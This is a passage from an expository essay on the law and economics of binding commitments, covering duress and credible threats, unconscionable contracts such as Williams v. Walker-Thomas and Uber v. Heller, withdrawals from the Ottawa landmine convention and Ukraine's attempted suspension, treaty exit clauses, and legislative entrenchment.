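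But if a victim cannot make a binding promise, the person threatening them may do something worse. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to identify him, but would have every reason to break that promise once free, so the kidnapper may kill him instead. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. An enforceable promise of silence would also let the kidnapper release him safely.

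Schelling's example begins after the kidnapping. If prisoners could bind themselves to silence, kidnapping would be safer for kidnappers, and more people might try it. Potential victims would gain only if the promises saved more lives than the extra kidnappings took. The rest of the public also has an interest in kidnappers being caught. English law has long refused to enforce promises that protect criminals like this. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a man forged his father's signature on promissory notes, and the father took on the debt after the bank hinted at prosecution. As the UK Supreme Court recounts, the House of Lords held that the agreement was illegal because it stifled a prosecution, and that the bank's pressure was a separate reason to set it aside.

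Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, make a similar objection to how courts treat threats to break a contract. They argue that courts should enforce the new terms whenever the threat was credible, meaning the party making it would have been better off carrying it out than keeping to the old terms.

For example, suppose a seller agrees to make a machine for 100, expecting it to cost 80, and the machine is worth 160 to the buyer. The cost then rises to 130, so the seller will lose 30 by delivering at the agreed price. Full damages for breach would be 60, the gain the buyer would miss, and a seller who had to pay that much would deliver. But a seller close to bankruptcy might end up paying only 10, and would rather break the contract.

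In general, the seller's threat to break the contract is credible if *C* − *p* is greater than *D*, where *C* is the new cost, *p* is the old price and *D* is what a breach would really cost the seller. The seller will deliver for *C* − *D* or more, which here is 120. If the buyer would also recover only 10 in court, the buyer will rationally pay up to 150, and gains 40 at a price of 120. But if the law lets the buyer cancel the increase after delivery, the seller expects this and breaks the contract, leaving the buyer with 10. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar add that asking whether the buyer had reasonable alternatives makes things worse. A buyer with good alternatives would not have given in, so courts applying this test cancel the agreements that buyers most needed to make.

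The buyer often cannot see the seller's costs, and a seller whose cost is still 80 may bluff. Suppose courts enforced every increase. A buyer who offers 120 is sure to get the machine and gain 40. A buyer who refuses gains 60 if the seller is bluffing and 10 if not. If the chance that costs have really risen is above 40%, the buyer does better on average by offering 120, but a bluffing seller then gets an extra 20. If the chance is below 40%, the buyer does better by refusing, and a seller whose costs really have risen will break the contract.

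Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that courts should enforce the increase only if circumstances had changed enough to make the threat credible. A bluffer would then gain nothing by asking. Courts may wrongly cancel some genuine increases, but the model can allow for this. If they cancel one in five, the seller will ask for 25 extra instead of 20 to compensate. A court could also limit the new price to what the seller needed, although it might get that figure wrong.

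Under this test, the fishermen's case depends on whether they would really have left. They probably could not have paid damages, but they would have lost the season's wages by leaving. They claimed at trial that they wanted more money because the company's nets were defective. Since part of their pay depended on how many fish they caught, bad nets could have made it worthwhile to go home. The trial judge heard conflicting evidence about the nets and found against the fishermen, which makes it more likely that they were bluffing.

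The argument is strongest when the seller's costs rise for reasons outside their control, and much weaker when people can make their own threats credible. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, argue that a victim should be able to set aside a commitment if the other side made its threat possible through spending meant only to transfer wealth. Agents in a commitment race do something like this when they bind themselves to punish anyone who refuses their demands. If courts enforced every deal that followed a credible threat, they would reward whoever bound themselves first. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Credible Coercion*, accept that relief can help when it deters people from making threats. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often the law can deter threats, which their model does not settle.

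### Telling a threat from a hard offer

People usually say that a threat makes someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer makes them better off if they accept. This leaves open what "worse" and "better" are measured against, which philosophers call the baseline problem. If the baseline for Times Travel was its usual 300 tickets, the airline threatened it. If the baseline was only the month's notice its contract guaranteed, the airline offered it new business on hard terms.

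Legal rights provide one baseline. The company had a right to the fishermen's work, so their refusal was a threat. Kiener and Patterson discuss two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty that support this approach. A customer demands that the owner of a struggling nightclub let him into the VIP area. In the first case he says he will otherwise stop coming, and in the second he says he will otherwise spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000, so the owner feels the same pressure both times and gives in. Dougherty thinks the consent is valid only in the first case, because the customer is free to stay away but has no right to slander anyone.

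On this view, desperate circumstances count as duress only if the other party is responsible for the pressure. In a 2018 case over a painting in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, a New York federal court accepted that the owners had sold it under oppressive conditions to reach safety, but found no duress because the other party had not caused those conditions. Kiener and Patterson defend this rule with an argument from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. Cancer patients want to be able to give valid consent to chemotherapy, even though they don't want to have cancer. Similarly, someone who could not make binding agreements while desperate would lose their best chance of getting help.

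Blackmail shows that a threat can be coercive even when the threatened act is legal. A person may report a crime to the police, but a court will not let them use that right to extract money. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes asking what the person would have done if nobody could have made the threat. If they would have done the same thing anyway, they gave a warning, but if they would have done it only to gain leverage, the threat was contrived. He argues that only contrived threats should count as coercion. The fishermen's threat was presumably contrived, because they would have kept working if they had no way to ask for more. The airline is harder to judge. If it cut the tickets only to get the waiver, Elhauge's test would allow the finding of duress that the English judges rejected.

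His test also differs from a test of credibility. He points out that contrived threats can be credible, since making a threat affects whether the person later carries it out. For example, someone who backs down may lose a reputation for meaning what they say. Proof is difficult because a court would have to decide what a party would have done in a situation that never arose, and the party has every reason to claim it would have acted the same way.

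Kiener and Patterson prefer to ask whether the person applying the pressure broke the norms for obtaining consent, and so lost the standing to hold the other party to the contract. They expect these norms to vary with the setting. In one example, a manufacturer urgently needs a part to meet a deadline, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying would be about as ruinous as missing the deadline, so refusing would be a reasonable alternative. They still call this coercion, and conclude that courts should drop the requirement that the victim had no reasonable alternative. But the supplier threatens only not to sell, just as the nightclub customer threatens only not to come. An English court would probably see both as hard bargaining. Treating them differently requires a norm against exploiting an emergency, and people in business may disagree about whether there is one.

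### Treaties signed under force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) has two rules on coercion. Under Article 51, consent obtained by threatening the person who signs has no legal effect. The usual example is the Czechoslovak president Emil Hácha, whom Nazi leaders pressured through a night in March 1939 until he signed away his country's independence. Under Article 52, pressure on the state itself voids a treaty only if it involves the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

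Such a treaty is void, not merely voidable. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the articles, considered that a state might want to keep the treaty once it was free of the threat, but reasoned that the two states could then make a new one as equals. Treating the treaty as void also protects a victim that is still too frightened to object.

Earlier international law accepted treaties that a victor imposed by force. The argument for this resembled Schelling's kidnapper example, since a victor has less reason to stop fighting if the loser cannot bind itself to the terms of peace. Article 52 voids such treaties only where the force was unlawful, so an aggressor that loses can still be bound by the peace it signs, while one that wins gets no valid treaty. Denying the winning aggressor a valid treaty makes conquest less attractive, but it can also make it harder for the victim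 to end the war by agreeing to terms.

At the conference that adopted the convention, a group of developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure too. Others feared that this would put too many treaties in doubt, because stronger states pressure weaker ones in most negotiations. The conference left the article unchanged and condemned such pressure in a separate declaration.

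### Unconscionable bargains

People can sign terrible contracts without being threatened. Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company in Washington, D.C. The store's printed contract let it repossess goods if she missed a payment. An obscure clause also spread each payment across everything she was still paying for. If she owed $10 on a bed and $90 on a radio, $1 of a $10 payment would go towards the bed and $9 towards the radio, so she would own neither until she had paid for both.

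In April 1962, when her balance was down to $164, she bought a stereo for $514.95. The store knew she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government, because the back of the contract listed that income and her social worker's name. She soon fell behind. Farr (2023), in *The Other Walker Thomas*, writes that she had paid on time for nearly five years before a US marshal seized everything she had bought from the store.

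A local appeals court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (1965), the D.C. Circuit held that courts did have this power. Judge J. Skelly Wright described unconscionability as one party's lack of meaningful choice, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. Lawyers call the first part procedural and the second substantive. For the procedural part, he asked whether each party had a reasonable chance to understand the terms, or whether the seller had hidden them "in a maze of fine print". The court sent the case back to the trial court to establish the facts, without deciding whether Williams's contracts were unconscionable.

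The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales and other commercial dealings that Congress had just enacted for Washington, lets a court refuse to enforce a contract, enforce it without the offending clause, or limit how the clause applies. If a court refused to enforce Williams's contracts, the store could not even use them to take back the stereo. If it struck the clause on payments, the store could reclaim the stereo but not the goods that her earlier payments would have paid off without the clause. It could also limit the clause, perhaps by barring the store from taking beds and other necessities. Striking or limiting a clause upsets the seller's expectations less than cancelling the whole contract, and it lets the buyer keep the fair parts of the deal.

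The Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020) also concerned a single clause. David Heller delivered food in Toronto using Uber's app, and in 2017 he started a class action claiming the company had violated employment law. Uber's standard contract sent disputes to mediation and then arbitration, with Amsterdam as the place of arbitration. Starting that process cost US$14,500, close to his annual income. The contract neither mentioned the fees nor attached the rules that set them.

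Seven of the nine judges held that the clause was invalid because it was unconscionable. For a contract to be unconscionable, they required unequal bargaining power, meaning that one party could not adequately protect their own interests, and an improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker one. They judged the bargain as it stood at signing, so the doctrine does not help someone whose reasonable contract later turns out badly.

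How a court measures unfairness depends on why the weaker party was weak. The captain of a stranded ship is better off with almost any rescue, so the judges would ask whether the rescuer charged far more than usual. Someone who could not understand the terms may have received something quite different from what they reasonably expected, as Heller did. Even if he had read the whole contract, he would have had no reason to suspect that starting a claim would cost so much.

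Uber wanted a stricter test that required gross unfairness, an overwhelming imbalance of power, a lack of independent advice, and a stronger party that knowingly took advantage. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, reasoning that accidental exploitation leaves the weaker party just as badly off. English law is closer to Uber's test. According to the UK Supreme Court, the stronger party must have exploited a serious disadvantage, such as poverty or ignorance, in a morally culpable way, so unequal power alone is not enough.

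### Uncertainty and the supply of credit

Critics of unconscionability complain that nobody can tell in advance which contracts a court will refuse to enforce. Justice Brown, who agreed that Uber's clause was invalid, thought the majority had greatly expanded the doctrine without giving real guidance on how to apply it. He would have relied on a narrower rule against clauses that keep people from resolving a dispute according to law. During the hearing, Uber's lawyer would not concede that even a $10 billion upfront fee would necessarily block a claim. Justice Côté dissented because she thought the parties should keep to their agreement to arbitrate, but she would have made Uber advance the money to start the arbitration.

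The majority replied that freedom of contract remains the general rule and that a standard form does not by itself prove unequal power. A company can reduce the risk by explaining unusual terms or making them less one-sided. This is a fair answer for the company that writes the form, since it knows the terms and can change them. It is less helpful to a business that negotiates hard with a weaker partner and wants to know how far it can go. Some cases may still be easy to decide under a broad test. *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, calls the result predictable given the steep upfront costs. Justice Brown's narrower rule would have decided this case just as well, but it would not have helped Williams, whose problem was losing her furniture rather than getting into court.

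Judge Danaher dissented in Williams's case. He thought that Williams had understood her position exactly. He also wrote that many people on public assistance need credit, and that some stores take big risks in selling to them because the stores' prices cover part of the risk. If courts strike out terms that protect these stores, the stores may charge more or stop selling to poor customers. This resembles the argument about credible threats, because a buyer gains nothing from the power to cancel a term if the store would refuse to sell without it.

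How much the buyers lose depends on what the clause is worth to each side. Suppose one customer in five defaults, and the clause lets the store take older furniture that it can resell for $100 but that is worth $300 to the family. Without the clause, the store loses an average of $20 per customer and may raise its prices by that much, but the average customer avoids an expected loss of $60. Buyers who understood the clause would pay the extra $20 to be rid of it, but few will look for a store with better terms if they do not know what the clause does. If the furniture were worth only $80 to the family, striking out the clause would hurt buyers, because they would pay $20 more to avoid an expected loss of $16.

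These numbers are only an illustration, and Danaher wrote that one could only speculate about the decision's effects. Testing his worry would require comparing prices and lending to poor customers before and after courts began to strike out such clauses. The worry seems less serious in Heller's case. Uber would be unlikely to stop signing up drivers in Ontario because it could not make them pay US$14,500 to bring a claim. It might have paid them less if it expected more lawsuits, but drivers who could not afford to bring a claim had no practical way to collect any pay that Uber owed them.

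## Leaving a treaty: the convention banning landmines

A state can often leave a treaty without proving anything, unlike someone who claims duress, who has to prove that the other side made an improper threat. Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which lets one state leave, usually after a notice period during which its obligations continue. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines has such a clause, but a state at war cannot leave until the war is over. Five of Russia's neighbours left the convention in 2025 and 2026, while they were at peace. Ukraine, which was at war, tried to suspend it instead.

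### What Article 20 requires

The Ottawa Convention opened for signature in December 1997, and 122 states signed it within two days. Its members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. They cannot make reservations, which are statements a state uses to exempt itself from part of a treaty when it joins. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

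Article 20 gives every member a right to withdraw. A withdrawing state must notify the other members, the UN Security Council and the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records as its depositary. It must also fully explain its reasons, though nobody has the power to reject them. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice, but if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains a member until the conflict ends.

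A state can therefore leave at the end of the six months only if it is not at war then. Suppose a state at peace gives notice on 1 January. If a war begins on 1 June and is still going on 1 July, the state must keep to the ban until the war ends, even if it was attacked. If the war begins on 2 July, the state has already left and may lay mines.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, contain a similar rule. A state can leave them on a year's notice (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). If it gives notice during a war, it stays bound until there is peace and the people the conventions protect have been released and returned.

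### Five states leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. Those four countries and Finland gave notice of withdrawal that summer.

| State | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

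According to the treaty's official record, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, each of these dates was subject to the condition about armed conflict. If Russia had attacked Poland in January 2026 and the fighting had continued, Poland would have had to fight without anti-personnel mines or break the treaty.

All five states cited Russia's war against Ukraine as a reason for leaving. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that leaving would let the country start planning to bring landmines back. Abramson (2026) wrote in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many withdrawals.

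Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality* that these states left in peacetime, while they still lawfully could, after seeing that Ukraine could not. The Baltic states are building a defensive belt along their borders that may include anti-personnel mines, but they plan to lay the mines only if fighting breaks out.

### Ukraine tries to suspend the ban

Ukraine ratified the convention in 2005 but was slow to destroy its mines. *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) is by two Ukrainian defence ministry lawyers, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, and was published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy. It reports that the stock fell from 6.4 million mines in 2006 to 3.4 million in 2020, and that much of the reduction came after Russia's first attack in 2014. In 2016 and 2018 Ukraine asked for a solution to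 the problems a member faces when another state attacks it, but the lawyers say it received no response.

On 29 June 2025 Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawing from the convention. Under Article 20, a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended, so the government chose suspension, a temporary halt to a state's duties while it remains a member. Parliament approved this on 15 July, with 299 of the 334 members present voting in favour. The law entered into force on 17 July, and Ukraine notified the Secretary-General the next day. According to an explanatory note to the bill, Ukraine still shared the convention's aims and intended to comply again once the military threat ended.

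The Ottawa Convention does not mention suspension. Ukraine relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. Under Article 62, a state may leave or suspend a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. A state cannot use the rule to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary, or rely on a change that its own breach caused.

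Ukraine argued that it had joined the ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. It also said that Russia's heavy use of mines gave the aggressor an advantage, and that Russian leaders intended to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation.

Critics replied that the treaty was written with war in mind. In *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2025) noted that the ban applies under any circumstances and that Article 20 specifically delays exit during a conflict. They argued that Ukraine could have foreseen some kind of war when it joined, even if not this one. They also cited Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which excludes the effects of an outbreak of hostilities from that convention's rules. But Ukraine might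 still be able to invoke the principle in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, because the International Court of Justice has accepted that the article reflects customary law, which applies to states independently of any treaty.

Robert Kolb, a professor of international law, was more sympathetic to Ukraine's argument in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He pointed out that Article 62 excludes changes the parties actually foresaw, but not changes they merely could have foreseen. Ukraine might argue that it never considered a long invasion by a state free to use mines. But Kolb thought it quite uncertain that the argument would succeed, and wrote that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force.

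The requirement that the change radically transform a state's duties looks especially hard for Ukraine to meet. Its duty not to lay mines is the same as it was in 2005, although keeping to it is now far more burdensome. The UNIDROIT rule on hardship could help a contracting party whose burden had grown this much, but Article 62 requires a radical change in the duty itself.

Kolb also considered other grounds for suspending the treaty. A state that can withdraw can arguably take the smaller step of suspending, but it would have to meet the same conditions, including the delay in wartime. Ukraine cannot claim that Russia breached the treaty, because Russia never joined it. Performance has not become impossible, and the other members have not consented. Even if Ukraine had a good case under Article 62, the Vienna Convention would require it to notify the other members and normally give them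 at least three months to object. Ukraine suspended the ban as soon as its law took effect.

Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected. In December 2025 the members met in Geneva and concluded that the convention does not permit suspension. According to *States Parties Affirm*, by the aid organisation NPA, the members confirmed that Ukraine still had to comply and called on it to keep working within the treaty.

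The meeting could state the members' view, but it is not a court. Zavorotko and Plotnikov had written beforehand that its opinion would carry little authority for Ukraine, because the members had done nothing for over ten years about a non-member's aggression against a member. Other states could try to sue, but Delval and Rogers note that they would first have to show that any member can enforce the ban, even if it is not a victim of the breach. In December 2026 Global Rift reported that Ukraine still described the treaty as suspended.

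### Closing the exit during a war

The case for the wartime bar is that a ban on a weapon matters most when armies want to use it. If members could leave as soon as fighting began, the treaty would not stop those that wanted to lay mines. NPA similarly argued that accepting Ukraine's suspension would let countries set aside their duties when civilians most need protection.

The people who benefit from the ban are also mostly absent when governments decide whether to drop it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest toll since 2020, and Global Rift puts the civilian share at 84% or more. Parties to an ordinary contract can release each other, but a farmer who may step on a mine ten years after a war has no say when governments release each other from the ban.

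Zavorotko and Plotnikov answer that Ukrainians know the danger to civilians better than anyone. As they see it, Ukraine can accept some harm to stop the Russian army, or let it advance and fill the land it takes with unrecorded mines. If they are right, keeping to the ban may not protect civilians. They also deny that Ukraine acted hastily, since the decision followed years of hesitation. A rule against leaving in wartime can keep a state from leaving in a panic, but it also binds a state that still thinks it should leave after long thought.

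The bar on leaving during a war may also make states leave earlier, or never join. Suppose a state gains 1 unit a year from membership while at peace, and would lose an extra 50 units by fighting a war without mines. If it could leave when a war began, it would have no reason to leave before. Since it can't, each further year of membership carries an expected loss of 50 units times the chance that a war begins that year. Once that chance rises above 2%, the expected loss is larger than the gain, and the state does better to leave. The clause then mainly binds states that thought war unlikely but ended up in one.

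This simple calculation probably overstates how much the bar itself contributed to the five exits. An army that has no mines gains little from permission to use them on the first day of a war. A state that had destroyed its stock would need time to buy or make more, so it might leave early under any rule. Kolb raises the related concern that states may refuse to join similar treaties because they fear being at a disadvantage in war.

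It is also unclear how far the bar restrains a state that stays in the treaty. Delval and Rogers write that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines intensively since the invasion, but Zavorotko and Plotnikov wrote in October 2025 that there was no information about any actual use. Ukraine has been investigating reports that its forces fired these mines around the city of Izium in 2022.

A treaty could deal with an enemy outside the ban in other ways. When states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons, many reserved the right to use these weapons against an enemy that had not joined or that used them first. A similar reservation would have addressed Ukraine's complaint about Russia, but it would also have allowed mines in the war where they have done the most harm.

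Another possibility is an escape clause, which lets a state suspend some duties for a limited time under set conditions. Several human rights treaties allow this in emergencies. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes a study of emergencies from 1976 to 2007. The study found that the states most likely to use such clauses were stable democracies where courts and voters could hold the government to account. These states usually announced which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments facing weaker courts tended to give no such information and to keep suspensions going for years. A suspension clause in the landmine treaty might therefore work for some members but give others an easy excuse to stop complying.

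### When a treaty has no exit clause

A bar on leaving during a war ends when the war does, unlike a constitutional rule that nobody may ever amend. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty allows or with the consent of all the parties. Some treaties do not mention leaving. For these, Article 56 presumes that a state cannot leave without the others' consent, unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. Special grounds, such as another party's serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances, can also release a state from a valid treaty, and a treaty imposed by unlawful force is void.

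Helfer describes this rule as an uneasy compromise between the lawyers who drafted it. Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the International Law Commission in 1963, wanted to let states leave trade treaties and alliances but not treaties on boundaries, peace or disarmament. Under his proposal, states could not have left a landmine ban that lacked a withdrawal clause, even in peacetime.

North Korea tested the presumption in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that the omission was deliberate, because other human rights treaties of the period had such a clause. It also concluded that the rights belonged to the people living in the country. The Secretary-General said North Korea needed the consent of every other party. North Korea seems to have accepted that it was still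 a party, and in 2000 it sent the committee an overdue report.

### Changing one's mind about leaving

A notice period gives the other members time to adjust and prevents a state from leaving one day and doing what the treaty forbids the next. It can also let the departing state reconsider, because Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. The Gambia and South Africa both announced in 2016 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court, which requires a year's notice. The Gambia then got a new president, and a South African court ruled that the government should have asked parliament first. Both countries revoked their notices in early 2017 and remained members.

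In *Wightman* (2018), a case brought by a group of Scottish, British and European legislators, the EU's Court of Justice decided whether the United Kingdom could revoke its notice that it was leaving the EU. The country had given notice in March 2017 under Article 50 of the EU Treaty, which sets a two-year period for negotiating a departure but does not mention revocation. The EU's Council and Commission accepted that a state could revoke its notice, but only if all the other governments agreed. Otherwise, they feared, a state unhappy with the talks could revoke its notice and give a new one to restart the two years.

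The court, citing the Vienna Convention in support, held that the United Kingdom could revoke its notice without the other states' permission. Requiring permission would have allowed them to force a state out against its will. A state could revoke until a withdrawal agreement entered into force or, if there was none, until the negotiating period and any extension ended. It had to decide through its own constitutional procedures, and the revocation had to be unequivocal and unconditional, which limited its use as a bargaining tactic. The United Kingdom did not revoke its notice, and it left in January 2020.

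North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how revocation can go wrong. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing member must describe those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it judges for itself whether they are serious enough.

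North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 11 June, a day before the notice would have taken effect, it announced that it was suspending its withdrawal. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that only one day of notice remained. If the suspension amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to give a new three months' notice and could not have left before April. The other members have never formally settled whether or when it left. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

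Pausing the notice would give a state a permanent option to leave with a day's warning, which defeats the purpose of a notice period. A state that clearly revokes its notice has to start the notice period again, which avoids this problem. But three months may be too short even for a state that follows the rules, since it can spend years acquiring nuclear material and expertise as a member and give notice only when it is nearly ready.

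### Duties that outlast membership

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases a departing state from future performance but preserves rights and obligations that arose earlier. Leaving is therefore like terminating a contract rather than rescinding it. The state also remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left, including any during the notice period.

Many investment treaties go further. States sign them to assure foreign companies of fair treatment, usually with a right to take disputes to arbitration. According to Helfer, these treaties commonly protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. If a company opens a factory in 2026 and the treaty ends in 2027 with fifteen more years of protection for existing investments, the factory is protected until 2042, but one opened in 2028 gets no protection.

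A long survival clause solves much of the hold-up problem in the earlier example of the buyer and the supplier. A company cannot move a factory after building it, so it needs protection that the host government cannot withdraw the following year. The government can still refuse protection to later investors. But a state that decides the treaty was a mistake may remain bound by it for two decades. Several Latin American governments have left investment agreements, complaining that arbitrators favour investors, and a long survival clause would keep them exposed to the same arbitrators.

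The International Criminal Court's statute lets a state leave on a year's notice, but its departure does not end cases already under way. Without this rule, a government could leave to protect an official whom the court was about to try. The Ottawa Convention has no comparable rule. Members that leave can start making and stockpiling mines as soon as their withdrawal takes effect, though they must still obey the general laws of war, as Article 20 confirms.

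### How common exit is

Exit clauses are common. Helfer reports that Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60% had one. Almost all of the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most treaties in the sample were between only two states, so the figures may not hold for large conventions. Notice periods most often last six or twelve months.

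Koremenos and Nau also found that withdrawal terms depend on what might tempt a state to leave. Notice periods tend to be longer where each state would gain by cheating while the others complied. Treaties more often make members wait some years before they can give notice at all where a government might later abandon a policy it sincerely wanted at the start. This waiting period, which pension schemes also use, protects a state's original plan from its later impatience, but it also makes the state wait longer to correct a plan that was wrong from the beginning.

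States use their exit rights, but not often. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals among 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. All of them came from just 191 agreements (3.5%), an average of about eight withdrawals each. Many were by states leaving an old treaty to join its replacement, so the total is a poor measure of how often states regret an agreement.

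### Exit as insurance for weaker states

A state may value an exit clause even if it never leaves. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that such clauses protect states that expect to be outvoted in an international organisation. The organisation may suit a weak state when it joins, but a majority can later change the organisation's policies.

Suppose the weak state gains 10 from membership and would lose 6, through sanctions and damage to its reputation, if it left without a legal right to do so. A majority could then impose losses of up to 16 on it before it would prefer to leave, making it as much as 6 worse off than if it had never joined. With a free right to leave, it would go once its losses from the policies exceeded 10. A veto would protect it better still, because it could block the policies and keep the full 10. This simplified example shows why the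 model predicts that powerful states will often offer an exit clause, which leaves them more freedom to set policy than a veto would, and that weaker states will accept it.

The researchers compared this prediction with the founding rules of 264 organisations created between 1944 and 2014.

| Voting rule | Organisations | Share with an exit clause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote per state | 122 | 57% |
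| Weighted votes | 48 | 77% |

The paper still found a difference between unanimity and the other voting rules after controlling for factors such as the organisation's subject and the inequality of power among its members. It does not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders choose both at once. But the result fits the idea that some states join only because they can leave. In the model, the majority stops just short of driving the weak state out, so an exit clause may restrain the majority even if nobody ever uses it.

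### What leaving costs

Exit clauses can also discourage cooperation. Helfer points out that states have less reason to invest in complying with a treaty if they expect their partners to leave. If a clause makes leaving too easy, states may use it opportunistically, but if it is too strict, they may not join, or may break the treaty when complying becomes more burdensome.

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt measured how a state's relations with the remaining members change after it leaves a treaty. He examined 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty while others stayed in. For each case, he looked at how often the remaining members joined other treaties that the departing state already belonged to. He compared the change in that rate after the state announced its departure with the change among similar states that had not been members of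 the treaty.

Over the seven years from the announcement, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer such treaties relative to the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that is about 339 ratifications instead of 368. States outside the treaty did not noticeably change their behaviour. Withdrawals are public, so if leaving gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, outside states should have become warier too. Schmidt concludes that the damage to cooperation comes mainly from the remaining members' experience of being left. The effect was larger when an exit attracted more attention, and withdrawals from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

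The two groups followed similar trends before the exits, which makes it less likely that relations were already getting worse. But states did not leave treaties at random, so an unmeasured quarrel could still explain part of the drop. The data also mostly omit states that stopped complying without giving notice. The study therefore cannot show whether leaving lawfully does less damage than breaking a treaty, which a government considering whether to use an exit clause would want to know.

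It is hard to say how much the landmine withdrawals will harm the five states. Only nine of Schmidt's cases involved security treaties, and he left out later exits from the same treaty because one departure can prompt others. The remaining members may also be unusually forgiving. Canada, which has troops in Latvia and helped create the convention, said it regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia.

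## How far a constitution or legislature may bind its successors

A government that signs a treaty binds itself to other states, which can hold later governments to it. A legislature that wants one of its own laws to last usually has no outside party to enforce it, because the body most likely to undo the law is the same legislature after the next election. It can try to entrench the law by making it harder to change than ordinary laws, or impossible to change. British and American law generally stops legislatures from entrenching laws through ordinary legislation, although constitutions routinely entrench provisions.

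### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that an act of Parliament cannot limit the power of later Parliaments. He also quoted Cicero's view that repealing a law also repeals any clause in it that forbids repeal (Sanders, 2021, *State Con Law Case of the Week*). *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) mentions an early example. An act of 1694 limited each Parliament to three years, but in 1716 a later Parliament raised the limit to seven, which also prolonged its own term.

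Logic doesn't require this rule. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, cited in Doran's *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (2018), called it one possible arrangement among others. Hart compared an all-powerful God who has the same powers at every moment, and so can never give any up, with one who can destroy his own omnipotence. Britain's Parliament resembles the first, and Israel's is closer to the second. Israel's Basic Laws stand in for a written constitution. Its parliament can pass one by a simple majority, but *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* notes that changing some of them requires a higher threshold.

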